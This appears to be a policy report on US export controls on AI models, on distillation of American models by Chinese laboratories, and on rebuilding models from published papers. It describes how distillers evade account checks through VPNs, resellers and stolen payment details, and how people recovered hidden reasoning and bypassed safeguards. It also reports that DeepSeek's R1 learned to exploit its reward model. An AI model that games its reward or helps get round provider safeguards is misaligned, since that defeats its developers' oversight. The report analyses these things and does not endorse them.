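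Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that it added little risk beyond that of other models, but the size of the added risk depends on what officials compare. If they compare what Amazon's researchers obtained with what other models can produce, Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 added almost nothing. If they consider what the underlying model could do without its safeguards, the added risk is large. The assessment then depends mainly on how likely an attacker is to remove those safeguards, and officials have not published an estimate of that likelihood.

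Mythos 5 passes the added-risk test more easily because, by Anthropic's account, no other model was as good at breaking into software. But only selected organizations could use it, so the danger came from stolen accounts, careless partners or stolen weights. A worldwide ban on foreign users would have reduced some of these risks, but it would not have stopped an intruder using an American partner's account.

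Both models would meet the capability test, but so might Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which remained available. Officials may have set a capability threshold that only the newest models reached, but they did not publish one. The members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had evaluated every model against the same standard, including open models that anyone could download. Commerce can't withdraw downloaded copies, so a consistent test would identify dangers that the department has no power to remove.

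The argument for acting early is also weaker for an API than for weights, because Anthropic could cut off every user of both models in an evening. Waiting is still risky, since an attacker keeps any working exploits the model has already produced. But officials can reasonably gather more evidence before restricting an API than before a developer publishes a model.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find. It is developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is the added-risk test, which favors a company when competitors' models have the same weaknesses. The other three would still help officials tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency. Nobody else can make that distinction from the public record of June 12.

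### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can examine its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials must develop benchmarks to decide which models the framework covers, and can work with developers to choose trusted partners for early access. The order expressly does not require a license or approval.

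Anthropic had shown the government its model before release, according to HSF Kramer, but this did not prevent the export controls. Critics in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the administration had bypassed its own framework to use a faster and less accountable power. A defender could answer that a voluntary review before release does not help with problems found afterwards.

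The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of its next release, GPT-5.6, and begin with a smaller group of approved organizations, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer. On June 26, the day Commerce partly exempted Mythos 5, a developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The developer described this as a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. Mayer Brown, which reports the announcement, does not name the developer, but it is evidently OpenAI.

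The government did not have to issue a license requirement to get this result. OpenAI may have agreed with the government's concerns, wanted to avoid a letter like Anthropic's, or both. When a company agrees to a delay without a formal control, it has no order to challenge, the public has no regulation to read, and the government does not have to argue that API access is an export.

When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." He expected more rules on releases, and *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he called the June controls a step toward objective, government-wide standards. But when a Republican member asked about the balance between rules and enforcement, he said he did not think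 more regulation meant more national security.

Commerce could write a public control instead of sending more letters. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary class of control-list entries that Commerce used for geospatial software in 2020, once officials settle on technical criteria for the models that worry them. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered. The entry would not resolve whether API access is an export, so Commerce would still need a convincing reading of "release" or a new statute.

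Until then, developers have to plan for the possibility of another letter. Commerce sends these letters privately, so another company could receive one without the public knowing. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

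## Developers' own limits on who may use their models

A company can refuse foreign customers whether or not the law requires a license or treats access to its models as an export. OpenAI and Anthropic were both turning away users in China under their own terms of service before Commerce sent its June 2026 letter. Chinese developers still seem to have got a great deal out of American models, although most of the evidence comes from the American companies and nobody has measured how much this helped them.

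### From GPT-2 to the API

Selling access to a model while keeping its weights private began partly as a safety measure. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then two recent Brown University graduates had already trained and released a copy of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

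GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May but did not release the weights, and began offering access through an API in June. It explained that sales would pay for research, that few customers had the computers to run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused an API but could not take back published weights. BLOOM, the first model of similar size that anyone could download, came out in July 2022 and was generally weaker. Keeping GPT-3's weights private therefore delayed open access to a model of that size by about two years, mainly because few organizations could afford to train one.

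Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named and defended the approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that developers have a middle option between publishing a system and hiding it: they can let people use it under rules about who may use it and for what, while preventing them from altering or copying it. He was writing about preventing misuse in general, but the same tools can exclude customers by country. The approach assumes that people can't reproduce a model if they can only send it requests.

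### What each check can detect

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes mainland China. The simplest way to enforce a list is to look up the internet address that a request comes from. This stops casual users, but the address shows only where the connection appears to start. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which route a connection through another country.

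A phone number or payment card gives the provider another clue to the user's country. Cards can also connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose shared payment methods and synchronized timing suggested a single operator. But CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the reseller networks Anthropic has found use false identities and stolen payment details.

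Identity documents and company records are harder to fake, but asking every customer for them would slow sales and drive some people away, so providers can require them only for the riskiest accounts. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Providers cannot learn from any of these checks what an approved customer does with the model's answers.

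A provider has to monitor usage to detect coordinated misuse. A single request for an expert data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look suspicious. Monitoring can reveal this pattern whatever names are on the accounts, but the provider may need weeks of traffic to be sure, and by then the customer has the answers.

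Closing an account takes effect immediately. Anthropic says it sometimes closes accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. But resellers replace closed accounts with new ones, and one network that Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

### The bans on Chinese customers

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote to developers in China that from July 9 it would block API traffic from countries it did not support. OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, but many developers there had been using the API anyway. The company gave little explanation beyond wanting to enforce its existing list of supported countries.

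The block had a large exception. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said that nothing had changed for its own customers, and eligible Chinese companies could still use the models from data centers outside China, even if they had lost their OpenAI accounts.

Chinese developers immediately tried to win over the other customers. Alibaba's cloud division offered them free usage and help moving to its Qwen models, and Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, advertised a relocation plan with free usage and training. The offers show that Chinese companies saw an opportunity, but not how many customers moved or whether the block improved Chinese models. RTÉ links the growth of Chinese models to the absence of American ones. But China's government also blocks ChatGPT, so Chinese companies would have had a protected home market whatever OpenAI decided.

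Anthropic went further in September 2025. Its terms already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organization controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including any they own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. The rule would exclude a Singapore firm 60% owned by a Chinese company, for example, but not a Chinese engineer at a California company. The Decoder described it as the first such policy from a major American AI company and noted that it also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

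Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. The policy left no opening like Microsoft's, because it also applied to customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

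Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites an executive's estimate, given to the *Financial Times*, that the cost was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualized revenue had recently passed $5 billion, so it was giving up a few percent of its sales. Zhipu again offered to help the excluded customers move.

An ownership rule is effective against companies that use their own names, but a developer can't use it to identify a Chinese laboratory that buys access from a reseller. Anthropic's later reports describe customers of that kind.

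### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in 2015 as a way to make small models perform more like large ones. Developers routinely use it on their own models to produce cheaper versions. Disputes arise when one company distills another's stronger model and the owner has forbidden it.

Suppose a laboratory has a model that writes decent code but is bad at fixing bugs in large programs. Its engineers prepare many thousands of repair tasks, send them to a stronger model and save the answers. They discard bad answers, for example those whose repaired programs fail when run. Then they train their own model further on the remaining tasks and answers. For each word of a saved answer, the training adjusts the model's weights to make that word more probable given the task and the words before it. The engineers then test the model and collect more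 answers on whatever it still does badly.

In Hinton's method, the weaker model learned from all the probabilities the stronger model assigned, such as 70% for one possible next word and 20% for another. An API customer usually receives only the words the model generated, which carry less information, so copying a model through an API takes more examples.

The stronger model can also help train a weaker one without writing the answers. In some of the DeepSeek requests that Anthropic described, Claude graded other answers against a list of criteria, and the Chinese model could then learn from the grades by trial and error. Distillers can also collect practice tasks. The most valuable material is a transcript of the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, because it shows the method as well as the result. American providers now usually hide the full transcripts,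 and the 2026 disputes are mostly about attempts to recover them.

Academic experiments give some idea of what a model gains by copying another. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning transcripts from a Google model. When the researchers also made it think for longer, it beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first model built for long reasoning, on competition mathematics. The Qwen model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the transcripts mainly taught it to reason at length with that knowledge.

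*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an earlier experiment by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found much smaller gains from training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought them almost as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed little improvement outside the tasks in the training data.

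The experiments suggest that distillation works best for a laboratory that already has a strong model and wants a particular skill. A distiller still has to pay for its own base model, and it gets neither the original's weights nor the research behind them. It also needs new access whenever the original improves. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

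The copy may also lack safeguards. Claude's refusals to help with a bioweapon come from training and from separate monitoring systems, and a distiller has no reason to collect those refusals. The new developer could add its own safeguards but isn't obliged to, so a distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe.

### The counts

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model. The committee relied heavily on information from OpenAI. No court has ruled on whether the practice is unlawful. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing the practice, using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees and new ways of hiding where requests came from.

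Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table combines those in its February report with those in its June 10 letter to senators, as described by The Standard, and its September figures, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

| Reported | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
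|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | about 24,000 for all three developers |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not stated | over 3.4 million | |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
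| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | not stated for the whole period |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping dates, so they can't be added together. Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime in September.

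OpenAI's figures are much smaller and cover only attempts to extract hidden reasoning, the subject of its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity across more than 15,000 users. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved was working together. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

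These campaigns are hard to spot because they can spread their requests across many accounts. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the Alibaba campaign in the September report averaged about 850 per account, which should stand out. The one in the June letter averaged about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. OpenAI's 4,000 users averaged four suspicious requests each over two days. A provider that looked at one account at a time would have missed most of this activity, so Anthropic and OpenAI look for patterns across accounts.

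### How much distillation contributed

The accused companies have mostly denied the claims or said nothing. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, nor did Zhipu in October. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In the 2025 *Nature* version of its paper on R1, its reasoning model, DeepSeek said that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately.

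The U.S. National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation have made the broadest claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement." They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

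The agencies' evidence for particular models has problems. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but at least nine of the twelve American models that the agencies list as sources for R1 and its companion V3 came out later. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, although the agencies say the collection ended in mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but that would not explain the three models released after the collection ended. They also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public for only three days in June before the government's order took it offline until July 1, and in July Moonshot was already denying that K3 was distilled. That leaves little time, though it doesn't rule out the claim.

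The published counts also don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Some of the traffic had other purposes. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure, and Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, sending almost 300,000 such requests in ten days.

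Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, discussed the February figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to its next model, but that the larger counts for Moonshot and MiniMax were potentially more useful. The later counts are much higher. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield about 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words) if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens. That is about 1% of the text that DeepSeek used for V3's initial training, too little to replace this stage for a large model. It is a very large amount for the later stage in which a model learns particular skills, where 1,000 examples were enough to make a difference in the *s1* experiment.

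Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. It competes with these companies and lobbies for chip controls, and it says that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that the controls have failed. But it was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason not to tell investors that competitors can copy its product cheaply. Independent researchers have confirmed part of the story by recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, before the providers fixed the weakness. Their work shows that the leak was real, but it does not show who used it.

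On this evidence, distillation probably gave several Chinese developers real help with coding and reasoning, but the claim that their models mainly depend on it is unproven. One reason to doubt that claim is that other laboratories have reproduced DeepSeek's published methods.

Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for controlling advanced chips, since large-scale distillation requires them. This is only partly convincing, because the provider's chips produce the answers. The distiller needs chips mainly to train its own base model and then train it further on those answers, though chip controls can still limit how good that base model is.

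### Official measures

Distillation mostly falls outside export law. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that current controls did not cover it. Zhipu has been on Commerce's Entity List since January 2025, so an American company needs a license to sell it a chip. But if using an API is not an export, as BIS's cloud opinions suggest, the listing does not stop Zhipu from sending requests to Claude.

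A provider can sue for breach of contract. OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. A judgment would be hard to enforce in China, though, and the defendant might be a reseller that has disappeared. It is also awkward for American developers to complain in public, because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) questioned where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins.

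In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share information with American developers. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act. The bill would have officials identify foreign companies that extract technical features from closed American models, and would allow sanctions against them. Sanctions could hurt a company like Alibaba, which has a large international business, but would matter less to a small laboratory with few foreign dealings. Officials would usually depend on the providers' own evidence to decide who was responsible.

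Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale also notes that developers can buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties, which neither sanctions nor account checks would easily stop.

The September advisory recommended that providers share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic chose a more open method for Fable 5. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, it told users that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer any request its classifiers flagged as distillation, and that they would be informed each time.

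### What API limits achieve

In October 2026 Anthropic reported its first large success against distillation. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The company had restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and closed tens of thousands of accounts. The estimate is Anthropic's own, covers its own platform, and may leave out extraction that the new classifiers fail to recognize. Anthropic expected distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and acknowledged that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defenses.

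The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the defenses led Anthropic to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a provider that checked 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 100,000 of them. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in the categories where it considers false alarms rarest, so some honest customers may pay for answers they never receive.

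One provider's defenses can also push distillation to another provider. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a report in The Information that the two developers turned to OpenAI's newest model after Anthropic tightened its protections, and relied heavily on its answers to train their latest models. The report was based on anonymous sources, and neither the developers nor OpenAI had confirmed it. But distillers have every reason to look for the least protected strong model, so limits at one company will achieve much less than similar limits at all the leading developers.

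Limits on access make distillation slower and more expensive even when laboratories can evade them. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable 5, found that the safeguards damaged its results too much, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. A laboratory that has to copy an older model gets a weaker result, and one that pays resellers and loses accounts every few hours spends more for each answer. Nobody has measured how many months of delay either effect causes.

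Limiting access also lets a provider see how people use its models. Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, including one from a user who Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military. The user wanted to analyze surveillance video of a particular person. Anthropic's country list and ownership rule were meant to keep out such users and had failed, but the company found the request and could close the accounts and warn officials. No developer would have known about the request if the user had been running an open model on a private computer.

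That advantage disappears if a distiller publishes its model. Zhipu had been collecting cyber abilities for GLM-5.3, then released its weights. The Commerce Department's testing center judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, and Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from American models, but Anthropic can't stop people from using a downloaded copy by closing their accounts.

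## What can be rebuilt from published papers and code

A Chinese engineer who loses access to Claude can still read most of what American researchers publish, because US export law does not cover published papers and code. Critics of restriction conclude that blocking accounts achieves little while the methods are public. Whether they are right depends on how much of a model a reader can rebuild from those methods and how long it takes.

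### Two versions of the claim

The strong form of the argument is that publication makes restriction useless, because anyone refused a model can soon build an equivalent. The weak form is that publication only shortens the delay that restriction causes. Suppose a foreign laboratory would need 24 months to match a restricted model on its own and nine months with the help of published work. Restriction would still delay the laboratory by nine months, 15 fewer than without publication. A government could accept the weak form and still want the nine-month delay.

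Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, comes close to the strong form. He argues that the reversal of the June order showed how hard it was to restrict Anthropic's two models while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The reversal is weak evidence for this because, as Cody notes, officials lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. His argument also concerns rival models that people could already use, whereas someone working from a paper would still have to do much of the work of building a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is closer to the weak form. He accepts that developers lose control of published weights but thinks controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

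### What a capable model needs

A developer needs an architecture (the design of the network), a training method, data, engineers who know how to run large training jobs, and computing power. Papers and code supply some of these much better than others.

| Ingredient | What papers and code supply | What the reader still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Often the whole design, with working code | Little |
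| Training method | The algorithm and the order of the stages | Settings and fixes that the paper omits |
| Data | Descriptions and some open datasets | The leading laboratories' own collections |
| Engineering know-how | Free software for large training runs | Experience of using it at scale |
| Computing power | Only ways to use less of it | The chips |

DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a lot of detail. It reports that the underlying model, V3, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. A reader learns what kind of data to collect and how much, but doesn't get the data.

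Know-how is harder to assess. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) classifies the decisions that a paper leaves out by how a reader can recover them. The code of a related paper sometimes shows how a borrowed component was adapted. Comparing many projects reveals conventions, such as the usual way of cleaning a dataset. Other decisions become clear only when someone runs the program, for example by judging from the training log whether it is working properly. Public repositories help a lot with borrowed components and conventions. But learning to read the log of a very large training run requires having such a run to watch, and few organizations can afford one.

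### GPT-3 and its successors

GPT-3 is a fairly good test of what readers can rebuild from a paper, because OpenAI described the model in detail in May 2020 but kept the weights private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next by examining GPT-3 and eight similar models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after GPT-3's paper | Who could get the weights |
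|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 months | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 months | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | July 2022 | about 25 months | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | August 2022 | about 26 months | Applicants, on approval |

Gopher was better than GPT-3, but OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had also tried but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

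Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. These figures are rough, and his range for GPT-3 is $15 million to $130 million. Better chips explain much of the difference between the two estimates, and free software and newly published methods also made the work easier. Even so, he estimates that computing for an average project of this kind costs about 16 times as much as salaries. Collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost less than $1 million.

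He concludes that computing power held developers back most, followed by expertise, while data and ideas were not serious obstacles. That counts against the strong form of the critics' argument, because the paper gave everyone the ideas and almost everyone still had to wait before they could rebuild the model.

DeepMind did not have to wait long because it already had the chips, engineers and data to build such a model. Cottier thinks it mainly lacked knowledge of how useful the model would be and how predictably it would improve with size. Evidence that something works may help such a laboratory more than instructions would. Selling access to a model also supplies this evidence, so a company that publishes nothing still shows its strongest competitors what is worth building.

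Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier research on how models improve with size, other developers would have needed about six more months to discover either one, with a range of 1 to 18 months. This is a guess, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how much delay withholding an important paper would cause.

The companies that worry American officials would probably take somewhere between Gopher's seven months and OPT-175B's 23 to rebuild a comparable model from published work. They have experienced engineers, as DeepMind did, but more trouble getting chips.

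### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. The company said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results, but it did not publish the details of its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published the weights and a paper explaining the method.

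DeepSeek's method uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question 16 times, and a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running the code. Each answer then gets a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It also limits how much the model can change in one round and penalizes it for moving too far from an earlier version.

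DeepSeek first applied this directly to V3's base model, in 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each that produced about 5.3 million answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on several thousand examples of more readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

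The paper also reports failures, which can save a reader months of work. DeepSeek used another model to reward answers that people would prefer, but R1 learned to exploit that model over long training. DeepSeek therefore used those rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds.

DeepSeek researchers published GRPO, the algorithm later used to train R1, in early 2024, before o1 appeared. It is a simpler version of an algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. American openness therefore contributed to R1, but a restriction on papers in 2024 would have come seven years too late to prevent that.

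R1 gives the critics a good argument, since OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead for only about four months. But DeepSeek could not have built R1 from papers alone. It also had chips, an experienced team and a very large base model that it had already paid to train. American officials allege that it trained on the outputs of American models, which would make R1 even weaker evidence of what can be rebuilt from published research.

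#### The open reproductions

Other groups then tried to reproduce R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) surveyed their work. DeepSeek had not released its training data or the detailed settings for the main training stages, so the groups assembled their own data and experimented. Open-R1, a project of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each.

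DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. Two open projects, Light-R1 and AM, matched the smaller model using Qwen models of the same size, scoring 73.0% and 72.7%. The contest has only 30 problems a year, so the differences among these three smaller models are not meaningful. Some scores may also be too high, because few of the projects reported checking that their training data contained no test questions. Light-R1 reported such a check, but AM did not.

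Within about 100 days, groups outside DeepSeek had rebuilt its smaller models. Most did so by training on R1's answers, which were easy to get because DeepSeek had published the weights. Their success shows how much others can rebuild with access to a published model, but it is much weaker evidence of what they can rebuild from papers.

Projects that used only the trial-and-error method are a better test. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the best open project of this type had reached 43.3% on the same contest by April 2025, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Its model had about 7 billion weights, roughly a hundredth of R1-Zero's, so much of the gap probably reflects the starting model. Readers can use the method for free, but it works best on a base model that few people can afford to train.

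#### Kimi K3

According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and it became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Fable 5 had come out five weeks earlier.

K3 is poor evidence about what people can rebuild from papers. Anthropic had not published how it built Fable 5, and Moonshot must have begun work on K3 well before June. Whether Moonshot distilled American models is also still disputed. K3 does show that at least one Chinese developer was already close to the American leaders in programming, whatever mix of its own research, published work and distillation it had relied on.

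### How much the leading laboratories still disclose

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mixture of its training data and the amount of computing used, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all three. The leading American developers now publish much less about their models than Meta's engineers had to work with when they set out to copy GPT-3.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 items of information about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index, since 55 of the items were new, others were stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example,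 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Thirty-four of the items concern what goes into a model, including its data, computing power and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclosed at most three of these each. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or makeup of their training data. IBM disclosed all 34 and was the only company to release code that lets outsiders train its model.

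IBM's openness does little to help a foreign rival, because its model is small. The company estimates that it spent $10 million in total on a version with 8 billion weights. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that had probably used the most computing power. This secrecy arose without an export rule. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies hide their data partly because of copyright lawsuits, and details of their computing partly because they see it as a competitive advantage.

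Even developers that release their models' weights often disclose little about how they made them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 out of 100. DeepSeek did disclose the type and number of chips it used and how long the final training run took. *DeepSeek-R1*, as published in *Nature* later in 2025, also includes many of the settings that Zhang and colleagues had listed as missing from the first version.

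Academic research is much more open than the development of the strongest closed models, whose recipes mostly don't spread. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to check 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that about 77% came with code. So general methods still spread freely, but the critics' claim that publication spreads "the same knowledge" is less accurate now than it was in 2020.

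### AI agents that reproduce papers

If AI agents could reliably turn papers into working programs, a small team abroad could make up for some of the engineers it lacks. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure how close agents are to doing this.

The best-known benchmark is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents 20 papers from a 2024 conference and asked them to write all the code and repeat the experiments without seeing the original code. A grading program checked 8,316 requirements. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the available credit. On three of the papers, people with doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The researchers also had to ask each paper's authors for details that a replicator would need but the text left out. All the models in that test are now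 several generations old.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran a stricter test in September 2026, using 100 of the NeurIPS papers. The agent had to reproduce one chosen result from each paper within a set tolerance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% in classifying satellite images. They grouped the papers by what was released with them, and ran each of four models once on every paper.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's successes |
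|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Published code seems to help a lot, although with so few papers the gap between nine successes and five could be due to chance. These percentages can't be compared with PaperBench's because PaperBench gives credit for partial work. People working without code have done better, at least on older papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

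The agents' mistakes suggest that the rates could rise quickly. Failed attempts used only 29% of the available computing time on average, and the most common error was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Better working habits would fix much of this. The benchmark also left out the strongest closed models, so the best agents available in late 2026 would probably do better.

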